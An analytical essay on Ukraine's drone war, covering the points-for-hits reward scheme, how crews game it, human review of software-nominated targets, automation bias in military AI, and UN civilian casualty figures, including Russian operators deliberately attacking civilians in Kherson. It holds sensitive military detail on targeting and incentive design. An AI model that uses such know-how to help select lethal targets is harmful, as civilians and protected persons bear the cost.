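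The ministry also tends to raise a reward when the battlefield is already changing. Andrii Hrytseniuk, who heads Brave1, told the Post that the Russians had pulled back their vehicles and were sending in small groups of infantry, so crews would have hit more soldiers and fewer tanks even with the old point values. The ministry has the data to separate the effect of the rewards from that of the Russian tactics, since it knows what each unit hit before and after every change in points.

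Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, expects crews to chase points even when this makes no tactical sense. For example, several drones may attack a target that one has already dealt with. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people are rewarded for improving it. He offers no data of his own, but Dymytro told the BBC that units deliberately attacked already disabled vehicles to earn more points. Crews have an incentive to do this because damaging a tank earns 20 points and finishing it off earns 40.

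A second attack on a tank is usually lawful and may be sensible, since the Russians can tow the vehicle away and repair it. Applying the same points structure to people is much more troubling. In May 2026, a wounded soldier was worth eight points and a dead one 12. If reviewers let a unit upgrade its claim, a crew gains four points by killing a soldier it has already wounded, who may by then be protected because he can no longer fight. None of the published accounts covers this case. Giving the same points for both would remove the incentive without disadvantaging the unit.

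Oleksandr Karpiuk, a drone pilot and army officer, complained to Shevko that the scheme neglected air defence systems and rewarded killing "the guy on crutches shifting between trenches". He objected on military grounds, because he wanted crews to go after more dangerous targets. But crews should also take particular care to check the legal status of a man on crutches.

The reward for prisoners, by contrast, encourages capture. Capturing a soldier earns ten times the points for killing him, so an attempt to capture him earns more points on average if its chance of success is above one in ten. In a field with no Ukrainian infantry or ground robot nearby, the chance is probably lower.

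The distance of a strike may matter more to civilians than any of these values. In January 2026, according to Military Times, Fedorov announced that the points for a strike would depend on its range, a change meant to disrupt Russian logistics. This encourages attacks in quieter areas further behind the front, where strikes need the most careful checks.

The pressure on a unit depends on how much it needs the points. In June 2025 many units received only about 20 percent of their drones through the scheme. The ministry also publishes rankings, which adds pressure over reputation. Shevko reports that some units withheld intelligence from their neighbours, which would also deprive those neighbours of information that could correct a wrong label. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko, who commands the Achilles drone regiment, blamed this on a minority of selfish commanders. In the Guardian report *Ukrainian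 computer game-style drone attack system goes ‘viral’*, another commander said that the competition stops as soon as the Russians launch an offensive.

The officials' second argument, that points send equipment to those who use it best, has more support. In *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*, a platoon commander told Kabachynskyi that dividing drones equally had stopped working once fighting intensified, and that his brigade now got more drones faster. But his brigade regularly ranked in the top five, so it benefited from the system. A poorly equipped unit can't earn the points it needs to get better equipment.

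Bird and Lukomski add that Ukraine is so short of munitions that crews can't waste them on careless strikes. That argument was more persuasive when they made it in June 2025. Averre reports that by November 2026 the market had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment. None of this evidence measures restraint. To measure it, the ministry would have to compare units that depend on points with units that don't, and see how often each kind hits something it shouldn't.

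### Points for holding back

Proelium Law notes that the law of war doesn't regulate the incentives an army gives its own troops. Lawyers judge each attack separately, and a lawful strike doesn't become unlawful because it earned 12 points. By the same reasoning, the ministry is free to withhold or deduct points for an unlawful strike. It has already deducted points for false claims.

A penalty alone could backfire, because units choose which videos to upload and would leave out any that might be penalized. The ministry could use Mission Control records to check for this. If a unit logged 200 attack missions in a week and submitted 60 videos, reviewers could ask for a random sample of the other 140. Those would show misses, jammed drones and perhaps strikes the unit preferred to leave out.

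The ministry could also reward restraint. Al-Majdalani reports that the scheme already gives more points for evacuating a wounded comrade with a ground robot than for hitting an infantry position. A pilot who steers away because a civilian comes into view could also earn a few points, using the same kind of video evidence. Some crews would stage such cases, but if the reward were smaller than for a hit and just enough to replace the lost drone, it would mainly remove a reason to continue the strike.

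### Training software on successes

Videos uploaded to earn bonuses may also help train the ministry's detection software. Their share of the training set isn't public, so what follows is an inference about the effects if that share is large.

The points would then affect what the software learns. Crews film what earns points, so the archive would contain many tanks from when tanks earned the most and many soldiers from after the points for soldiers increased. It would hold little from places where crews couldn't film a second video, such as the area 10 to 15 kilometres behind the line. Because it collects successful strikes, it would also hold almost no farm trucks that a pilot looked at and left alone. A model needs many examples of both civilian and military trucks to learn to tell them apart.

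The same gap affects conclusions about weapons. If two types of drone each had 900 confirmed hits, but one needed 1,000 flights and the other 6,000, they would look equally good from the uploads alone. Brave1 prepares analyses of how each product performs in combat, and their reliability is limited by its data on failed flights. Mission Control may supply that data for 2026, but the older footage probably has no such record.

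Any such bias would spread beyond Ukraine. Averre reports that Britain chose 12 companies from 92 applicants to train models on the Ukrainian data, and that Denmark's military AI centre gained access in November 2026. The companies and the centre can correct for missing civilian vehicles by adding footage of ordinary traffic, provided someone tells them what is missing.

### Reviewing 8,300 hits a day

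An analyst in Kyiv sees the videos that the unit chose to send. The analyst can use them to judge whether a drone hit a truck, and can find duplicates by comparing times and places. The videos don't include the surveillance that led to the attack, although an analyst with access to the Delta record could presumably look it up.

Analysts review the videos after the strike, so they can spend an hour on a difficult clip, but the volume leaves much less time for most. October's total works out at about 8,300 confirmed hits a day, each with at least two videos, not counting any claims that reviewers rejected. The BBC doesn't give the size of the team. If 100 analysts worked eight hours a day, each would have less than six minutes per hit, and 50 analysts would have less than three, which is enough time to see an explosion but not to reconstruct the decision to strike.

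Analysts can refuse points, and refusing is easier for them than for an officer in a command post, because no comrade's safety depends on it. Their employer, Brave1, is in a more awkward position because it verifies the hits, runs the market in which units spend the points and promotes the scheme. Hrytseniuk summed up the scheme's philosophy to the Post as "The more you destroy, the more you receive". Every hit his analysts confirm also adds to a total that ministers like to cite. But each false claim deprives the state of a drone that another unit could have used, so Brave1 has a reason to be strict about fraud but no comparable reason to look for unlawful strikes.

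The ministry's monthly series gives confirmed hits but not rejected claims. Confirmed hits rose from about 3,400 a day in January 2026 to 8,300 a day in October. A sharp fall in the share of claims rejected over those months could mean that units were reporting more honestly or that analysts had less time to check each claim.

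## Whether human review has become nominal

The analysts in Kyiv who confirm hits can deny a unit its points after a strike, but only people earlier in the chain can stop an attack on the wrong target. The changes that made Ukrainian strikes faster also affected how much time those people have to decide and what they gain by approving.

### The argument that approval is a formality

The Khartiia officer's figure of three to five minutes from a report to the first shells includes the gun crew's work, so the decision itself takes less time. The commander who decides usually leads the unit that wants the strike, and he may be losing men to the gun on his screen. His unit earns points for a confirmed hit but nothing for refusing a strike. The ministry doesn't publish how many targets officers turn down, and the outside assessment of Delta that it announced covered information security.

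Together, these conditions remove the usual ways of catching a mistake, because no outside headquarters has to agree and there is no known record of refusals for inspectors to examine. Each condition is tolerable alone, since armies have long let junior commanders fire at what they can see, and a quick decision can be a good one.

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument", because operators nearly always face pressure to defer to the software's speed and authority. An operator gains little by correctly overruling the software, whereas everyone is happy when he correctly agrees with it.

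This is a scenario rather than a measurement, and it leaves out the operator who wrongly agrees with the software. He may face severe consequences if he has shelled his own infantry, but if he has killed a farmer in occupied territory, he may never learn of the mistake.

Software can also influence what people notice before it raises any alert. CSIS reported in 2025 that algorithms in Vezha ranked live videos by how much was happening in them and gave low priority to reconnaissance flights over fairly empty fields. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but operators might miss a quiet video that would have shown them villagers still driving along a road.

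Griselda, a Ukrainian program linked to Delta, transcribes intercepted Russian calls, picks out names and places, and puts the results on the map. Its founder told CSIS that this cuts human labour by 99 percent. Drone crews can then send a drone to look at the location, which is a real check if the intercept concerned a tank. But if it concerned a command post in a house, a crew that expects to find one may take two parked cars as confirmation.

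### What live video changes

One reason to doubt that human review has become nominal is that the pilot usually watches the target until the link fails or the drone hits. Software would have to take over much of the judgment to make review nominal, and in early 2025 it had not. CSIS found that people still did most of the classifying and logging in Vezha. The ministry reserved its automated analysis of recorded video for the hardest material, such as footage from high altitude. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly two million drones, so about one in 200 had such features. Guided strikes have multiplied since then, but from that small base.

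Live video lets a person check a target well when it is a tank in a field or soldiers in a trench. The check is weaker for a house, because the camera shows only the roof and the yard, and for a truck that the pilot marked from two kilometres away, when it was a few pixels wide.

The officer's approval is more likely to be nominal than the pilot's decision, because an officer who knows that the pilot will look again has a reason to approve quickly. This does little harm if the pilot understands that he is responsible for checking the target. But a pilot who receives a target through Target Hub may assume that someone else has already checked it, and so might an officer in a neighbouring brigade. Commanders could prevent this with a standing rule about who verifies what, and some units may already have one.

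### Soldiers who don't trust the software

In *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told Nover that every branch of the Ukrainian military she had spoken to had said, "we don't trust technology yet". She said units could already have combined a chip that recognises targets with one that flies the drone, but they did not let such drones attack by themselves because there were still far too many mistakes and false positives.

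In one case, Bondar said, software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian. Nobody died, and the people who caught the mistake concluded that they could not leave such decisions to a machine. She doesn't say whether this happened in combat or in a test.

Distrust works against automation bias, because operators who expect mistakes look for them. It also fits Andreasen's observation that experienced pilots often fly the last stretch by hand. But Bondar called the human role a safety measure more than an ethical one, and said that Ukraine did not put ethical questions first. A check that soldiers designed to protect their own side will be good at finding Ukrainians among the targets, but it may be much worse at finding a civilian or a Russian who is trying to surrender.

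The distrust may also fade. Bondar was speaking in 2025, and the ministry has since enlarged its training data and added night detection. As software makes fewer mistakes, operators get less practice at catching them. In March 2003 the software of an American Patriot air defence battery classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification, partly because Patriot crews had good reason to trust their system, and fired, killing both airmen.

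According to CSIS, the developers of Avengers built a separate set of test footage, with tanks under nets and in bushes, that lets them measure false positives. The ministry therefore probably knows the system's false-alarm rate, but it hasn't published it. CSIS gives a rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound.

### Ten minutes for every hit

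In June 2026 Ukraine confirmed 6,674 hits a day. A slower check, in which a second officer from outside the unit that wants the strike spent ten minutes on each target before the attack, would take about 1,100 hours a day, or some 140 eight-hour shifts. Finding 140 qualified people a day among Delta's users would be inconvenient but not impossible.

| What the second officer reviews | Targets a day | Minutes each | Hours a day | Eight-hour shifts |
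|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every confirmed hit | 6,674 | 10 | 1,112 | 139 |
| Every confirmed hit, briefly | 6,674 | 2 | 222 | 28 |
| Every attack, if half of them miss | 13,348 | 10 | 2,225 | 278 |
| Light vehicles only | About 500 | 10 | 83 | 10 |

Confirmed hits are a poor count of decisions because they leave out misses and refused targets and include events that need no such review, such as Russian drones shot down. The calculation also leaves out the time crews already spend watching a target before they report it. It therefore shows only how much time an extra review would take and can't show that anyone skips a review now.

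The larger drawback would be delay. In ten minutes, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres, and a howitzer firing two rounds a minute sends 20 more shells at Ukrainian positions. Part of the review could happen during the drone's flight, but the crew might then have to keep it in the air while they wait for an answer, using up its battery within range of Russian jammers.

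Delay matters much less for a dugout or a house, which will still be there in ten minutes, and those are the targets that are hardest to assess from live video. The ministry could therefore limit the extra review to strikes where it would help most. In 2025 Ukraine confirmed 62,000 hits on light vehicles, the military category easiest to confuse with civilian traffic. If these had grown as fast as the overall total by June 2026, there would have been about 500 a day, and reviewing them would have taken ten shifts. Delay would still be a problem for moving cars, but an officer could ask for a second look at parked ones.

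This weakens the argument that the war moves too fast for a separate check. There is no time for one when a gun is firing or a soldier is running between trees. For many other targets, commanders have chosen, perhaps reasonably, to use their people and time elsewhere.

### When crews shoot down their own drones

Air defence gives some idea of how people decide when they are short of time. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, has described cases in which Ukrainian forces shot down their own drones, according to 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*. He blames the extremely limited time operators have to identify an aircraft, but doesn't say how many seconds they get or how many such incidents there have been. Some of the lost drones cost as much as $300,000.

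He also describes the opposite mistake. Pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar aircraft because it might be an expensive drone belonging to Ukrainian intelligence, when it could be a Russian one returning home. So these crews do refuse targets, even under pressure, when they fear the consequences of being wrong.

The account doesn't mention software nominations, but it shows that live video and a human decision don't prevent misidentification when there is too little time. It also shows how armies learn of such errors. A unit that loses a $300,000 drone asks what happened to it. When a Ukrainian crew hits the wrong car in an occupied village, the people with the strongest reason to ask are on the other side of the front, so the army may not learn of the mistake.

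### Civilians killed by short-range drones

The UN's human rights monitors count the civilians these weapons kill. Their category of "short-range drones" includes FPV drones and drones that drop grenades or mortar shells, but excludes long-range attack drones such as the Shahed.

| Period | Killed | Injured | Killed per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 | 19 | Denisova |
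| 2025 | 580 | 3,295 | 48 | Denisova |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | 70 | Reuters |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 | UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine |

Denisova's *Civilian casualties double in Ukraine amid escalating short-range drone attacks, UN says* (2026) gives the yearly totals. Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) gives the half-year figures. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, gives the October figures.

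The monthly reports don't divide these casualties by side. The latest breakdown for short-range drones alone is in *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin from the same UN mission, which covers the war up to April 2025. By then the drones had killed at least 395 civilians and injured 2,635. Russian attacks on territory under Ukrainian control caused 89 percent of the casualties. The rest, about 330 people, were in occupied territory, where the attackers were presumably Ukrainian. Some of those strikes hit public transport and clearly marked ambulances, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025).

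More recent figures by territory cover all weapons. In October 2026 the mission verified 372 civilian deaths, 12 of them in occupied territory. Russian authorities claimed at least 90 deaths there that month, and at least 59 in Russia itself. The mission has no access and could not verify the vast majority of these claims. If the Russian figure for occupied territory were right, about one in five of the civilians killed in Ukraine that month would have died there, rather than the one in thirty the mission verified. Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* reports that the mission verified 25 deaths in occupied territory in July.

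Both sides deny targeting civilians. The gap between the civilian deaths attributed to each side is too large to be explained by poor access alone, but the share caused by Ukraine is uncertain, and nobody knows how many of those deaths came from strikes on targets marked in Delta.

### Full human control and the "human safari"

In Kherson, a city on the west bank of the Dnipro across from Russian troops, people call the Russian drone attacks on civilians a "human safari". Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025), based on 39 interviews with survivors and witnesses, documents such attacks along about 400 kilometres of the lower Dnipro. The UN mission geolocated more than 100 Russian videos from Kherson region. They show operators scanning large areas, choosing moving cars that were clearly visible on screen and following them before attacking. In some cases the drones appeared to attack the first vehicle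 that moved. Others followed buses on their regular routes and dropped munitions through the ventilation window in the roof.

In October 2024 a 68-year-old man was driving home with his wife after buying vegetables when he noticed a drone behind the car. He stopped, got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed. The operator dropped a shell on him. He survived with injuries.

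The Zaporizhzhia strike, in which software apparently picked the target, killed three people, but most of the deaths in the UN's figures come from FPV drones, whose pilots see the target live. Many of the operators in the Kherson videos could see that the target was a car, had time to follow it and could have flown away. They had the information, time and authority for a proper review, so their review was not nominal in that sense, and they used it to attack people whom the law protects. The UN mission found that they had violated the principles of distinction and precaution, and that some incidents may amount to war crimes.

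Human control of a drone is therefore a poor test of whether its target is lawful. Answering the four questions establishes whether someone could have stopped a wrong strike, but not whether they wanted to. That depends on orders, discipline and whether anybody investigates. Ukrainian prosecutors opened 6,771 criminal cases over short-range drone attacks in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Invaders increasingly use short-range drones against civilians, 127 killed in Kherson alone* (2026), but the Russian operators are mostly out of their reach.

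The UN mission suggests that some operators of short-range drones may have assumed without checking that men were soldiers. About two-thirds of the civilian casualties from these drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent for other weapons in Kherson region. Part of the difference may arise because men spend more time outdoors or driving near the front.

A local official told the mission that a drone had killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down a street. The Russians later posted the video on Telegram, describing him as a Ukrainian soldier. Anyone who reviewed the clip only to see whether the drone had hit him would have counted him as a dead soldier.

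None of this is evidence that Ukrainian crews behave the same way. The UN mission could study Russian operators because pro-Russian channels published their videos, but it had no public Ukrainian footage from occupied territory to examine.

### The Palantir entry in the OECD's monitor

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, runs a public database of AI incidents. One entry, OECD's *Palantir's AI Systems Implicated in Military Targeting and Civilian Harm in Ukraine*, states in its summary that Ukraine's use of Palantir's systems reportedly led to civilian harm, "including lethal strikes on children". The summary alone does not supply the missing proof that targeting software has killed civilians there.

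The entry names no strike, place, date or victim. Its text is labelled "AI generated" and cites an unnamed article, so a reader can't trace the claim to a witness or an investigator. The entry classifies the case as an incident because the software processes battlefield data and selects targets, which can cause injury or death. It treats either harm or "the potential for harm" as sufficient, a standard that almost any military use of AI would meet.

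The sentence about children could come from an accusation in the unnamed article, or the program that wrote the summary may have mixed up two wars. Either way, the entry doesn't show that Palantir's software played a part in a strike that killed civilians in Ukraine. The OECD warns against reporting the information as its official view.

Even a well-documented strike can leave the software's part unclear. An American attack on a school in Minab, Iran, killed nearly 200 civilians in 2026. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* attributes it to what appears to have been faulty historical data and a lack of diligence by the people who checked the intelligence. RUSI's analysts also think AI tools were almost certainly involved in tracking the target, modelling the strike or choosing the weapon. They call the strike a human error, but it would be just as fair to say that people let a false record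 pass through a fast system. An investigator would need the system's logs to establish how much the speed mattered.

### What a lack of known cases can show

Neither Andreasen nor the Times reporters describe a Ukrainian strike on a wrong target that began with a software cue nobody checked, and Bondar's case of a misclassified soldier was a near miss. If such strikes often hit Ukrainian troops, soldiers would probably have talked about them, as they have about lost drones and false claims made to earn points. The lack of such accounts is modest evidence that software rarely causes Ukrainians to kill their own troops.

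There is much less evidence about harm to civilians in occupied territory. The UN can't check the accusations Russian authorities make there, and those authorities have lied often enough that outsiders tend to discount even their true accusations. The UN counts cases by weapon and place, not by how the crew found its target. Survivors couldn't supply that information, because a drone leaves the same crater whether its target came from a resident's report or a marker from the Avengers software.

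Linking these casualties to software cues would require Delta's records, including the first cue, the label the operator gave it and the video the pilot saw. Ukraine has good military reasons to keep those records secret, but it could let a small group of cleared investigators, from its own prosecutor's office or an allied government, check them against the UN's cases from occupied territory. About 330 casualties up to April 2025 is a manageable number of files. If most turned out to have begun with software cues that nobody examined, the argument that review has become nominal would be strong. If none had, the ministry would have a far better defence than repeating that AI recommends and a human decides.

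### Few civilians near the front, and what changes in towns

Defenders of the present system also point out that most Ukrainian attacks take place in a strip that has lost nearly all its inhabitants, where almost everyone who moves is a soldier. If 998 of every 1,000 people whom drones spot there were Russian troops, an officer who approved every target without looking would be right 99.8 percent of the time. In a village further back where 300 of the 1,000 were residents, the same officer would be wrong 300 times.

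The emptiness of the strip lowers the risk to civilians and probably explains much of the imbalance in the UN's figures, since Russian drones fly over Kherson and other inhabited towns. But it also means that a clean record near the front does not prove careful review, because a careless officer would have almost the same record. The absence of civilians also does not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are most common in that strip.

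The strip is also getting wider. The UN mission reported in 2025 that the reach of short-range drones had grown in a year from about 10 kilometres beyond the front to about 30, which brings more inhabited places within range. Ukraine's mid-range drones and the extra points for distant strikes also tend to widen the strip.

Towns make each step harder. CSIS found that dense buildings, fog and darkness can confuse both recognition software and well-trained operators. Soldiers use the same roads, cellars and cars as residents. According to CSIS, the types of target that the ZIR recognition module can identify include civilian cars and minivans. This could help a pilot avoid a civilian car, or lock onto it because soldiers often drive them. Most residents of occupied towns are Ukrainian citizens, and some have relatives in the army, so Ukrainian crews have a motive for care that the Russian operators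 opposite Kherson lack.

Short-range drones can kill and injure many people in a crowd. On 4 April 2026, a strike on a market in Nikopol, across the Dnipro from Russian-held territory, killed five people and injured at least 26, according to *Civilian casualties in Ukraine rose by 49% in March compared with February* (2026).

People also remain in places that look empty on a map. Farmers still work near the front, though Bluewin's *UN* (2026) reports that fear of drones has cut the harvest in the Kushuhum area south of Zaporizhzhia from 30 hectares a day to between three and five. Half of the civilians killed in front-line areas in March 2026 were older people, some on their way to collect their pensions. Drones have also prevented evacuations on both sides of the line, according to UN Ukraine's *Attacks against Ukraine’s energy infrastructure and update on the human rights situation* (2026),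 so an officer can't assume a village is empty because it was ordered to evacuate.
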